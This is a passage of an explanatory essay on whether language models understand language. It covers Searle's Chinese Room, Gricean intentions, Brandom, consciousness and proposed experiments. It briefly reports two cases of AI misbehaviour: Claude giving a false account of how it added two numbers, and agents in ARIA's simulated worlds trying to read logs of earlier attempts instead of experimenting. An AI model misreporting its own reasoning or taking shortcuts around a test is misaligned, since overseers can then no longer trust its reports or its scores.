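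The room's scale also makes intuitions about it unreliable. A model that uses a trillion parameters for every token performs about two trillion multiplications and additions per token. At one operation a second, without a break, Searle would need about 63,000 years to produce one token and more than eight million years to write a hundred words. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compare him to somebody who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no glow and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves, when the magnet's waves simply oscillate too slowly to be visible. Tim Maudlin objects that speed can't matter to understanding itself, since meeting aliens who think a thousand times faster wouldn't show that people fail to understand their own languages. Both points can be right, because slowness could make understanding hard to recognise in the room without preventing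 it.

### Is "syntax is not enough" argued for or assumed?

Searle later put his case more generally:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither the same as semantics nor enough to produce it.
4. Therefore programs by themselves are not enough to produce minds.

Syntax here means the shapes of symbols and the rules for arranging them, and semantics means what the symbols are about. The argument depends mostly on its third premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Chinese Room is the support for that premise, but in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* Searle calls it a "simple logical truth". If he is right, the room only illustrates the premise; otherwise, the premise is no more secure than the disputed intuition that nothing in the room understands Chinese.

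SIUE's *Searle*, a set of university course notes, argues that, as a matter of logic, syntax is not sufficient for meaning, because the same symbols and rules fit infinitely many interpretations. This is true of marks on paper, and Putnam used a circular list of objects to show that it is true of whole languages. But a running computer differs from marks on paper because its symbols are voltages, which cause other voltages and sometimes start a pump.

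David Chalmers made the point with a parody. Recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake. The conclusion is absurd because following a recipe is a physical process, which can produce a cake even though the printed recipe alone can't.

Searle's answer is that a program can run on anything, even water pipes, so whatever a particular machine's materials can do doesn't come from the program. A cake, for example, is crumbly because of its flour and butter, and following the same recipe with sand would not produce a cake. But some things depend only on organisation, such as long division, which is the same whether a person does it on paper or a machine does it with water. Searle is right if understanding depends on materials, as crumbliness does, and wrong if it depends only on organisation. The thought experiment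 can't settle this, because both sides agree about everything that happens in the room. They disagree about whether organisation is enough for understanding, and Searle assumes that it isn't.

### Do word vectors put meaning in the room?

The journalist Robert Wright (2024), in *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, argues that language models have made Searle's argument obsolete because they map words to meanings. He illustrates this with a chart of lethality against speed, on which a rattlesnake might be at (8, 3), closer to a scorpion at (5, 2) than to a tiger at (10, 10). A model's vector for "tiger" has far more dimensions, and Wright thinks its function is comparable to that of whatever stores a person's knowledge of tigers. He adds that models with cameras also connect words to things, since a user can point a phone at an apple and ask what it is.

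Searle could put all these numbers in the rule book. He would look up a Chinese symbol, find 8 and 3, do some arithmetic and pass out another symbol, without learning that the 8 relates to danger or the symbol to snakes. Wright contrasts language models with a rule book that only turns one meaningless string into another. But Searle mentions in his paper that Schank's program also used a stored representation of restaurants, and he held that his argument applied to any formal program. Adding a camera is a version of the robot reply.

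*Verbal parity* describes a more careful version of Wright's idea and credits it to the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson. On their view, a room that only looked up replies would understand nothing, but one that worked out its replies from an internal model of how things in the world relate would understand Chinese. Evidence of world models inside networks would then count in favour of understanding. Searle would reject this standard, so the evidence can persuade only people who already think the right kind of processing is enough for understanding.

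Wright is more convincing when he proposes a definition. He suggests that understanding means using structures of information that work broadly like those a human brain needs to understand. Researchers can investigate whether a model has such structures. If understanding requires the experience of understanding, he thinks the question may never be settled. Searle's 1980 paper briefly mentions consciousness near the end, although Wright says it never does. Searle allows there that a different chemistry might produce consciousness, but no step of his argument depends on consciousness. By 2010 he was describing his conclusion as one about "consciousness or intentionality", where intentionality is the property of being about something. The original argument doesn't directly support that change.

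### What it takes to mean something

Bender and her co-authors denied that language models have communicative intent. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of what such an intent involves. On his account, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends three things:

- that it should produce a response in her audience, such as a belief
- that the audience should recognise this intention
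- that recognising it should be part of the audience's reason for responding.

A mechanic who leaves a bald tyre where a customer will see it may want him to believe he needs a new one, but she hasn't told him so. If she says "You need a new tyre", she wants him to see that she is telling him this, and to believe it partly for that reason.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words have no literal meaning without intentions. The sentence "There is something in the boot" can be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English. The words don't settle which, so the speaker's intention must. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all language, because any string of sounds or marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and something about the speaker has to connect it with one of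 them. They accept that people can still gain true beliefs and even knowledge from a chatbot. Mallory, in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, starts from the same puzzle and proposes that people who talk with a chatbot are engaging in a kind of fiction.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit intentions, because one might object that small children mean what they say without thinking about conventions or audiences. A speaker has such an intention if her internal representation of a situation explains what she says about it. This concession is sensible, but it makes their second premise, that models lack such intentions, a claim that researchers can check by looking inside a network.

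Some of their reasons for the premise are mistaken. They say a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word means an animal or a piece of sports equipment, but that is true only of the starting vector, which attention then adjusts to fit the surrounding text. They also say a model uses only stored information about which tokens go together. But when researchers replaced the features for Texas inside Claude, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Van Duijn and colleagues report that researchers could also insert a different planned rhyme, and Claude then wrote a different line to reach it. In both cases an internal state explains the output, as an implicit intention should.

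Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the state must be about Texas and not merely about patterns of tokens. That is fair, but their objection then depends on whether a model's internal states refer to anything. A plan to end a line with "rabbit" is also only a plan about words, not an intention to get a reader to believe something.

Their argument from randomness is better. A person giving directions chooses among phrases that all express the same belief. A model picks tokens partly by chance, and one choice may lead to a true answer and another to a false one. If a model told seven motorists in ten to loosen the wheel nuts before raising the car and told the other three to raise it first, it would be hard to say what the model meant about the right order. Better performance does bear on this argument, because the argument applies less to models that answer more consistently.

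### Do agents have communicative intentions?

Grice's conditions are easier to apply to models that work towards a goal for hours. Suppose a software agent can't reach a database it needs and writes to its user, "Please give me read access so that I can finish." The agent carries on if the user grants access and looks for another way if not. It has a goal in the functional sense, and the message is a means to it. The message also works as Grice described, since the user helps because he recognises it as a request.

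A sceptic may say that the goal belongs to the user who set the task. Searle held that people extend their own intentionality to their tools, which is why they say that an automatic door "knows" when to open. But employees get goals from employers and still have intentions. A stronger objection to the case for agents is that post-training rewards messages that get results, so an agent could learn the habit of asking for access without representing what the reader will recognise. To meet Grice's conditions, the agent's choice of message should depend on how it expects the reader to take it.

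The evidence that language models meet Grice's conditions is mixed. Van Duijn and colleagues report that models can often work out what a speaker implies. For example, a speaker who praises a colleague only for always being on time may not admire that colleague much. But a model that correctly describes what somebody believes doesn't always act accordingly. Current agents seem to have goals, in a functional sense, and some grasp of their readers, but nobody has shown that they meet all of these conditions.

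In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) use a shorter argument to reach a much stronger conclusion, that language models are complete linguistic and cognitive agents. They start from ordinary observations of what ChatGPT does, such as answering questions, and add assumptions about how mental states depend on one another. The starting point is the weakness, because someone who thinks that answering a question requires an intention won't grant that ChatGPT answers questions, only that it produces text that people can use as answers.

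### Answering for what one says

Bender's objection is partly about who is accountable for a text and, as in her umbrella example, what a speaker has committed himself to. The philosopher Robert Brandom built a theory of meaning on commitments of this kind. For him, an assertion is a move in a "game of giving and asking for reasons". A mechanic who vouches for the wheel nuts commits herself to giving the customer reasons and to what follows from her claim, such as that the wheel won't come off on the way home. She also entitles him to repeat the claim to others and to refer them to her if they challenge him.

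Brandom describes a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. It may sort colours as reliably as a person, but it doesn't treat "red" as implying "coloured" or ruling out "green", so it hasn't grasped the concept. A text-only model has never seen red, but it can say a great deal about what follows from something being red. Good reasoning is therefore evidence that a model meets part of Brandom's standard. It doesn't show that the model has undertaken a commitment, because that depends on others being able to hold it to what it says.

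Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that present-day models can't make assertions at all. The argument can be put in four steps:

1. To assert something is to pass on knowledge by giving one's word, which requires the ability to cooperate with the listener.
2. Cooperation requires "discursive respect", a disposition to give proper weight to what the listener wants from the conversation and to act on it.
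3. Present-day models are incapable of discursive respect.
4. Therefore they are incapable of assertion.

Almotahari thinks this also casts doubt on whether the models know what words mean. The underlying thought is close to a remark Almotahari quotes from the philosopher John Haugeland, that the trouble with AI is that "computers don't give a damn".

Defenders of chatbots argue that a traveller who hears an airport announcement that her gate has changed learns the same thing in the same way whether an employee or a computer makes it. The computer may only "quasi-assert" the change, but the difference seems to be just a matter of labels. Almotahari replies that if quasi-assertion works without cooperation, it is a different way of passing on knowledge, and suggests that a model may be more like a reliable clock.

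The third step is the doubtful one. Discursive respect is defined only by what speakers are disposed to weigh and do. Developers train chatbots to work out what users want and respond accordingly, so a good enough chatbot might meet the definition. Almotahari avoids this result by holding that real respect gives whoever has it a moral standing that current models lack. But then treating its users better could never show that a chatbot respects them, unless something else had already established its moral standing.

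### In the game without playing it

Pete Wolfendale, an independent philosopher, agrees with the sceptics that current models have no beliefs, intentions or stable view of the world, but he denies that their output is meaningless. According to Belshaw's summary in *LLMs are "in the game, even if they’re not strictly playing it"*, Wolfendale thinks that models may inherit some content from human text, and he compares their output to a rumour. No single person may have intended a rumour in its final form, yet people can interpret it, question it and trace where it came from.

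Comparing a chatbot's output to a rumour is a good answer to the claim that words mean nothing without a speaker's intention. The rumour "The garage on the corner is closing" still means that the garage is closing, even after fifty people have passed it on and changed it along the way. The comparison describes a chatbot less well, because people can ask a chatbot to explain what it said, which they can't do with a rumour.

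According to Belshaw, Wolfendale thinks that people differ from current models in that others can ask them for reasons and reshape their views. But chatbots also give reasons when asked, and often change their answers when a user shows that they were wrong. Their reasons may not be the real ones, as when Claude gave a false account of how it had added two numbers, but people also invent reasons. A clearer difference is that a correction to a chatbot usually lasts only for that conversation, so the next user to ask may get the original mistake. A mechanic who kept repeating mistakes after being corrected would soon lose her customers' trust.

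That difference is at least partly a matter of engineering. A developer could give a model a lasting record of what it has told people and have it warn them when it discovers a mistake. Such a model would do much of what a responsible speaker does. Law and custom would still determine whether anyone accepted it as a party that can owe an explanation or pay for damage.

Critics reply that accountability concerns a speaker's social standing, not its cognition. Parliament could make chatbots legally liable without changing their parameters, and they would understand no more than they did before. People can also understand what they say without being accountable for it. For example, a witness with complete immunity from prosecution understands her testimony as well as any other witness does.

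A follower of Brandom can accept the example and point out that the witness learned to speak among people who corrected her and expected her to keep her word. On this view, such a history of correction gives words a right and a wrong use, so immunity on one occasion changes nothing. The reply about social standing therefore succeeds against the claim that a speaker must be accountable each time she speaks, but it leaves open whether she must have learned language by being held to account. Post-training repeatedly corrects a model's use of words, so a Brandomian who still excludes models has to say what that correction lacks. One possible answer is that the model never corrects anybody in return.

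### Does somebody have to feel it?

Searle came to treat understanding as tied to consciousness. The philosopher Terry Horgan makes the connection explicit, concluding that a state can be about something in its own right only if it has a felt character. Harnad asks for a robot that can act on what its words name, but thinks that even this robot might lack the feeling of understanding. In the blog post *Doing and Feeling*, he remarks that mechanisms for detecting and reporting internal states range from burglar alarms to language models. He finds it remarkable how well the models use words to do this, which concerns their behaviour, not whether they feel anything. In June 2026 the writer Ted Chiang argued in *The Atlantic* that fluent conversation is no evidence of feeling, according to a summary by GPT that Harnad posted in *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*.

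Critics answer that people often understand without any such experience. A driver deep in conversation may stop for a "Road closed" sign and have no memory of reading it. Psychologists have found that a word flashed too briefly to notice can still speed up recognition of a related word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye cite evidence that many abilities survive in people whose conscious memory is damaged. The philosopher Larry Hauser applied the point to the Chinese Room and suggested that Searle might understand Chinese there without being aware of it.

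These examples vary in strength. The driver may have been briefly conscious of the sign and then forgotten it, and the flashed word shows only that the brain registered a related meaning. None involves someone unconsciously following a long proof. The people in all of them are also otherwise conscious. Searle held that an unconscious state could be about something only if it could become conscious, so he could accept every example and still deny that a system that is never conscious of anything understands.

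There is a stronger argument against the view that understanding requires conscious experience. Suppose you ask someone for the sum of 5 and 7. She has the experience of hearing "What is the sum of 10 and 14?", but she answers 12, and she always responds correctly to what people actually say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to question what the experience contributes. Most people would surely say that she understood the question and also had a strange experience. People also teach and learn language by responding to what others say and do, without access to one another's experiences. If understanding has a conscious element, it must be something other than the experience that goes wrong here, and those who think it has one need to say what it is.

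Another version of the view ties understanding to life. Searle compared asking whether other materials could support a mind to asking whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. He thought human understanding comes from the biology of a certain kind of organism, though he allowed that Martians made of different stuff might also understand. Others emphasise that living things have something to lose. Van Duijn and colleagues note that an agent that deletes a file and can no longer open it gets feedback from the world, but it has no physical stakes, since a model can't yet die or hurt itself in any meaningful sense. Tom Ziemke, a cognitive scientist, has argued that a robot with layers of bodily regulation might have a basis for emotion and meaning.

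Having something at stake may explain why an animal pays attention to the world, but it is harder to see why understanding a particular subject would require it. A mechanic who doesn't care whether a car gets home can still understand its wheels. The results in mathematics already count against the claim that systems with nothing at stake will eventually reason badly, at least for abstract subjects. Someone could still claim that these systems don't really understand, however well they reason, but no result can count against that claim, and it raises Searle's question about organisation and materials again.

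### What a verdict would imply for moral status

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) use "inflationist" for anyone who thinks that at least some everyday psychological terms apply to language models. One can be an inflationist about understanding without thinking that models feel anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a program might understand without being conscious, and that a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding language.

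A common view is that a being matters morally if it can suffer. The robot would then matter, but the program might not, so proving a theorem is no evidence that a model has a welfare to protect. But if a sceptic defines understanding to include consciousness, a model that understood would have to be conscious, and its theorems couldn't show that it understood.

Asking the model doesn't help much either. In 2024 ChatGPT told a questioner that it understood English words, but after the questioner brought up Searle's argument, it said it didn't truly understand meaning. Van Duijn and colleagues report that researchers generally consider such statements weak evidence about consciousness. Some researchers instead compare the design of AI systems with what theories of consciousness require, but there is no agreed measure.

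Almotahari also connects understanding with moral status, but reasons from what people owe models to what models can do. On this account, partners who work together owe each other respect in return for respect, and one who accepts it without returning it is "mooching". If chatbots respected their users, users would owe them respect too. Almotahari holds that users owe them no such respect, and infers that chatbots are not cooperative speakers and can't make assertions. Anyone unsure whether people owe chatbots respect should be just as unsure of that conclusion.

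## Which experiments would tell the rival views apart?

An experiment can separate two views only if they predict different results, and their defenders must commit to those predictions beforehand. Suppose a model correctly explains why a motorist should loosen the wheel nuts before raising the car. A sceptic can say that it has absorbed thousands of web pages about tyres, and an opponent can say that it understands. Both expected the right answer, so neither has a reason to change their mind. Mitchell and Krakauer argued that both camps work with vague and often human-centred ideas of understanding, which makes it hard to get them to commit to predictions.

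Some of the objections imply predictions that experiments can test. If models only recombine text, they should fail when a task needs an idea that no text contains. If nobody can learn meaning from form, a text-only model should be unable to match words to the things they refer to. If high scores come from shortcuts, models should have some abilities without the others that usually accompany them in people. If a model has no world model, changing one fact inside it should not change its answers to related questions.

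The Chinese Room and the objections about accountability and consciousness predict no failures in any of these cases. The dispute about reference depends mostly on how a model was trained. Opponents of these objections also predict nothing if they count every success as understanding and every failure as a slip.

### What a horse and some babies can teach testers

In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or stood out of sight. Hans had been reacting to tiny movements people made when he reached the right number.

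Babies' behaviour has misled researchers too. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched a wooden shape try to climb a hill while a second shape helped it up and a third pushed it down. Most then reached for the helper, apparently because they preferred kindness. Another team noticed that the climber bounced at the top after being helped. When they made it bounce after being pushed down instead, babies tended to choose the shape that had pushed it.

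Melanie Mitchell, Krakauer's co-author, has used both cases to urge AI researchers to study models the way psychologists study animals and babies. She advises them to look for other explanations of their own favourite results, run control experiments to test those explanations, vary the task, study the errors and repeat other people's work. Unlike animals and babies, a language model can produce an explanation of how it reached an answer, but Claude's false account of how it did addition shows why testers shouldn't rely on such explanations.

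Models also find ways to reach an answer that the testers overlooked. ARIA (2026), a British research agency, places AI agents in simulated worlds whose rules they have to discover by experiment. In early runs, when logs of previous attempts were visible, the agents sometimes tried to inspect them instead of experimenting.

### A model that has never heard of relativity

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a test whose answer would not be in the training data. He would train a system on knowledge up to about 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (IISc, *Fireside Chat*, 2026). He called this a true test of AGI and said that today's systems couldn't pass it.

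Zahavy (2026), a researcher at the same company, makes a prediction that the test could refute. *LLMs can’t jump* argues that a language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but is "structurally incapable" of arriving at the assumptions. Einstein had too few observations to generalise from, and nobody can deduce a theory's starting points. Zahavy thinks finding those starting points needs a third kind of reasoning, abduction, which means inventing a hypothesis to explain something puzzling.

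For this purpose 1911 is a poor date, because Einstein had already taken part of the leap in print. In 1907 he proposed that gravity and acceleration have the same effects, and in 1911 he used the idea to calculate how far the Sun bends passing starlight. The two theories give different angles:

1911: 2GM / (c²R)  1915: 4GM / (c²R)

Here G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Sun's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. Einstein's 1911 figure was 0.83 seconds of arc, and general relativity gives about 1.75. A model that applied only the physics of 1911 should therefore give an answer about half the correct value.

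A better experiment would train a series of models with different cut-offs, including 1906, before the idea about acceleration appeared. *SciTBERT* (2026) provides a template. It trained a separate model from scratch for every year from 2013 to 2025, although those models fill in missing words and can't write out a theory. Each historical model would receive the puzzles of its time, such as the small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, and could request the results of any experiment feasible at the time. In half the runs, testers would also supply Einstein's assumptions. Zahavy's view implies that, as models improve, success will rise only in the runs with the assumptions. Hassabis expects that a good enough system will eventually succeed without them. Both men expect failure today, so it wouldn't show which of them is right.

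Early attempts have mostly failed. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) summarises a *Nature* report on Michael Hla, an independent researcher who trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it evidence that later led to quantum theory and relativity. When told about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. That is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but the model usually imitated the language of old physics books.

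Hla's failures are poor evidence about language models in general, because the model was so weak. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested its base version, GPT-1900, on easy school science questions. It got 36.7% right, where guessing would get about 25%, and on harder questions it did no better than guessing. The successes are doubtful too, because the standard model's training data included some text from after 1900, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the documentation for a stricter version.

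The largest historical model described so far is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Its training text predates programmable computers, but in *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) showed it a few Python programs and asked it to write others. Given 100 tries at each problem, it solved some, but every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, it was given a function that shifted each letter forward five places and wrote the reverse function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

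Levine and colleagues think this success suggests that talkie understands inverse functions. With 100 tries, though, a model could find a one-character change without understanding it. A harder test would use a function that doubles a number and then adds five. To reverse that, the model would have to subtract five and then halve the result, so swapping a symbol would not be enough.

The main difficulty is keeping later knowledge out of the model. Talkie has picked up facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany, and an earlier version could list laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president. Such facts can get in when later editors add introductions to old books or libraries give scans the wrong dates. Post-training can also introduce modern knowledge and style. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers, and after this stage a smaller version wrote in lists,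 like a modern web article. Luo and colleagues instead built their training answers almost entirely from words in old source passages.

Researchers look for leaks by measuring how surprising a model finds descriptions of later events:

surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes

If a model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2⁻¹⁵⁰, the surprise is 1.5 bits per byte. A sharp rise in surprise after the cut-off would suggest that little has leaked. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cut-off, found a gradual rise that began before 1840. Models of older text showed a rise whether or not their training data stopped in 1840. Average surprise also can't rule out a single leaked page, and one page about relativity could invalidate Hassabis's test.

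Using a modern model and hiding its later knowledge would be far cheaper, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a model to act as if it had an earlier cut-off doesn't reliably remove that knowledge. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, turns famous discoveries into puzzles without the technical terms. This makes an answer harder to look up, but the model may still recognise the puzzle.

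A half-right theory would be the most ambiguous result. Judges who know relativity may read it into a vague sentence about pulses or curved paths, so they should check the model's figures for Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight before reading its explanation.

### An octopus in the laboratory

Bender and Koller predicted that their octopus could never connect English words with things, however much text it intercepted. To test this, researchers need a world they know completely. They could simulate an island with 200 kinds of object that float, burn, roll, and can break one another. A second program would describe events on the island in an invented language, and a language model would train on those descriptions alone. A separate vision network would learn only from camera images of the island.

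A matching program would then pair the language model's words with the vision network's objects by looking for similar patterns of distances, as in the puzzle with the unlabelled paint samples. Testers would give the program no correct pairs at first, then one, then several, and score only the words whose pairs they had not supplied.

The two views predict different scores as the model is given more pairs. If form carries too little information about meaning, as Bender and Koller hold, the score will stay at about 0.5%, the rate for guessing among 200 objects, because learning which object is "coconut" doesn't help the model identify "rope". If the structure of text reflects the structure of the world, the score will start well above chance and reach its maximum after a few pairs.

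Harnad's account suggests a different curve, one that would stay low until the supplied words were enough to define others, then climb. He estimates that a learner of English needs about 1,000 such words, so one or two pairs should make very little difference.

A second island would make the predictions more precise. Suppose every object in the east has a counterpart in the west that behaves in exactly the same way but has a different name. The structure alone would not distinguish east from west. With no pairs supplied, a perfect matching program should get every word right in about half the runs and swap every word with its counterpart in the rest. Supplying a single pair should make every word right in every run, so accuracy would jump at the first pair instead of staying flat or climbing slowly.

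Published experiments have covered parts of this design. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few labelled directions and tested it on the rest, but GPT-3's training data included text about real compasses. Li and colleagues matched words with images using thousands of known pairs. Jha and colleagues needed no pairs, but both of their models were trained on text.

The program that writes the descriptions could leak the answers, for instance by always naming objects in the order they appear on camera. Objects should also appear equally often, or the matching program could pair the most common word with the most common object. A flat line might only mean that the matching program missed the right pairing, since there are about 10³⁷⁵ ways to pair 200 words with 200 objects. To check, researchers could have it match two language models trained on different descriptions of the same island. If it succeeded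 there but failed with the objects, the failure would probably not be due to the search.

A steep line would refute the claim that form carries too little information. It wouldn't settle whether the words referred to anything before the matching program connected them to objects, and Bender could still say that the model has no communicative intent.

### Teaching people and models the same new word

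The study of "potemkin understanding" used familiar concepts, so models could have memorised the definitions. An invented concept avoids this. For example, a repair could be called "plindled" if somebody has to undo a correctly done step to do something else, and then redo it later. A mechanic who fits a wheel correctly, but has to take it off to reach a brake pipe and then refit it, has done a plindled repair. If she takes it off because she fitted it badly, the repair isn't plindled.

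Researchers would give a model and a group of adults the same one-page lesson, followed by four tasks:

- define the word
- sort 20 repairs, half of them near misses like the badly fitted wheel
- describe a new plindled repair
- find and correct a mistake in somebody else's use of the word.

They would repeat this with 100 invented concepts and count how often each learner passed all four tasks on the same concept. Suppose a model passes each task 90% of the time. If its successes are unrelated, it will pass all four on 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the concepts. If it either grasps a concept and passes all four tasks or doesn't grasp it and fails all four, the figure will be 90%. With 100 concepts, chance would typically move the result by about five percentage points, so the difference should be clear.

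Sceptics who think models define concepts without grasping them should predict a figure for models well below that of people who do equally well on the separate tasks. Their opponents should predict about the same figure for models and people. The human group is essential because people also misapply ideas they can define, as Mazur's physics students did.

An invented word can still be close in meaning to a familiar one. A model might treat "plindled" as "redone", which would be right for most repairs but wrong for the near misses, so the near misses should count heavily in the scoring. Effort is another confound because bored volunteers make careless mistakes, so researchers could pay them for correct answers.

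The result would be ambiguous if a model did well on everything except inventing examples. It might not have grasped the concept, or post-training might have taught it to prefer typical examples to unusual ones. Asking the model to judge its own example, without saying who wrote it, would help to distinguish these explanations. Unlike a person, a model can't use the new word a week later unless it keeps notes, and the two sides should agree beforehand whether this counts against it.

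### Changing one fact and following the consequences

The Rhine flows north, from the Alps to the North Sea. Suppose researchers edit a model's internal activity so that it represents the river as flowing south. The model should now answer that an unpowered barge would drift from Strasbourg towards Basel instead of towards Cologne. It should also answer that a chemical spill at Cologne could reach Strasbourg. Its answers about the river's length should stay the same.

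Before making the edit, researchers would agree on 20 questions whose answers should change and 20 whose answers should not. They would also make a random edit of the same size, to see how many answers change from the disturbance alone. Finally, they would tell the unedited model in the prompt that the Rhine flows south. If it then gets 18 of the first 20 questions right, 18 is the most they can fairly expect from the edit.

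If the model answers from one representation of the river, those 18 answers should change together as researchers gradually strengthen the edit. If it uses a collection of shortcuts, only the answers to questions worded like the original fact should change. Beckmann and Queloz's view that many mechanisms work at once predicts a result in between, so if about half the answers changed in every experiment, that would favour their view over the other two.

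The Othello edits passed a test like this on a small board, where changing one disc changed the moves the network predicted as legal. Replacing Texas with California inside Claude changed the capital it gave, but that tested only one consequence. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a model's parameters so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The following year Roi Cohen and colleagues checked the consequences of thousands of such edits and found that models often failed to change related answers. Stating the new fact in the prompt generally worked better.

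Cohen and colleagues' result gives some support to the idea of separate shortcuts, but the editing methods may be partly responsible for it. A model can store one fact in several places, and an edit that misses some of them will leave old answers in place. A mixed result is ambiguous unless researchers can show they found every copy. People aren't fully consistent either. Psychologists have found that people often keep reasoning from a claim after accepting that it was false.

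It can also be unclear which answers should change. If the Rhine flowed south, for example, the Alps might have to be elsewhere. The simulated island avoids this problem because its program can calculate every consequence of making coconuts sink.

### What are predictions and bets worth?

Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, has put a prediction on record with money attached. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out a bet dated 30 December 2024. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

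- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write obituaries of newspaper quality without inventing facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar
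- make a Nobel-level scientific discovery that changes its field
- turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if Brundage wins, and Brundage gives $20,000 if Marcus wins. For the bet to be worth taking at those odds, Brundage would normally need to be more than 91% sure of winning, and Marcus only 9%. But each has promised to donate his own sum whatever happens, so the bet mainly decides who chooses the charity. Marcus and Brundage warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

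The bet is still open in December 2026, with just over a year to run. An early forecast by 54 people on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. Models have since made progress on two of the tasks by mastering unfamiliar games and producing computer-checked proofs of new theorems.

Brundage can miss only two tasks and still win, so he needs at least one of the prize-level book, the screenplay and the scientific discovery. The proofs of 2026 may be his best hope, but the judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science and whether the proofs changed a field. Opinions already differ on an easier case, the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. 张 reports that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called it real conceptual progress, because the AI introduced small new abstractions, but distinguished it from a leap like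 Einstein's.

Whoever wins, the bet will measure ability more than understanding. Most people who understand English couldn't write a prize-winning novel, so a win for Marcus wouldn't show that models understand nothing. The tasks also don't follow from a theory of what models lack, whereas Bender and Koller's prediction about adding three and five did, so their argument lost support when GPT-3 got the sum right. Zahavy's prediction is valuable because it also follows from such a theory.

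Some sceptical claims are also narrower than they sound. A February 2025 headline on Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page reads "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI". Leading models have since relied on rewards and tools as well as greater size, so their successes don't refute that claim. A fair judgement of anyone's record would require all their dated predictions, including the dull ones, and all their opponents' predictions too, because a few famous failures mainly show which predictions people remember.

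The four experiments would put more pressure on the rival views, though none of them bears on every view:

| Experiment | "Models only recombine text" | "Form can't teach meaning" | "Models have no world model" | "Models have functional understanding" | Chinese Room, accountability, consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical cut-off | Success only when testers supply the new assumptions | No prediction | No clear prediction | A capable enough model succeeds without them | No prediction |
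| Laboratory octopus | No clear prediction | Chance score on every word without a supplied pair | Little match between words and objects | High score after a few pairs | No prediction |
| Invented concept | Good definitions, poor use | No prediction | No clear prediction | The four abilities go together as they do in people | No prediction |
| Edited fact | Only similarly worded answers change | No prediction | Related answers change separately or not at all | Related answers change together | No prediction |
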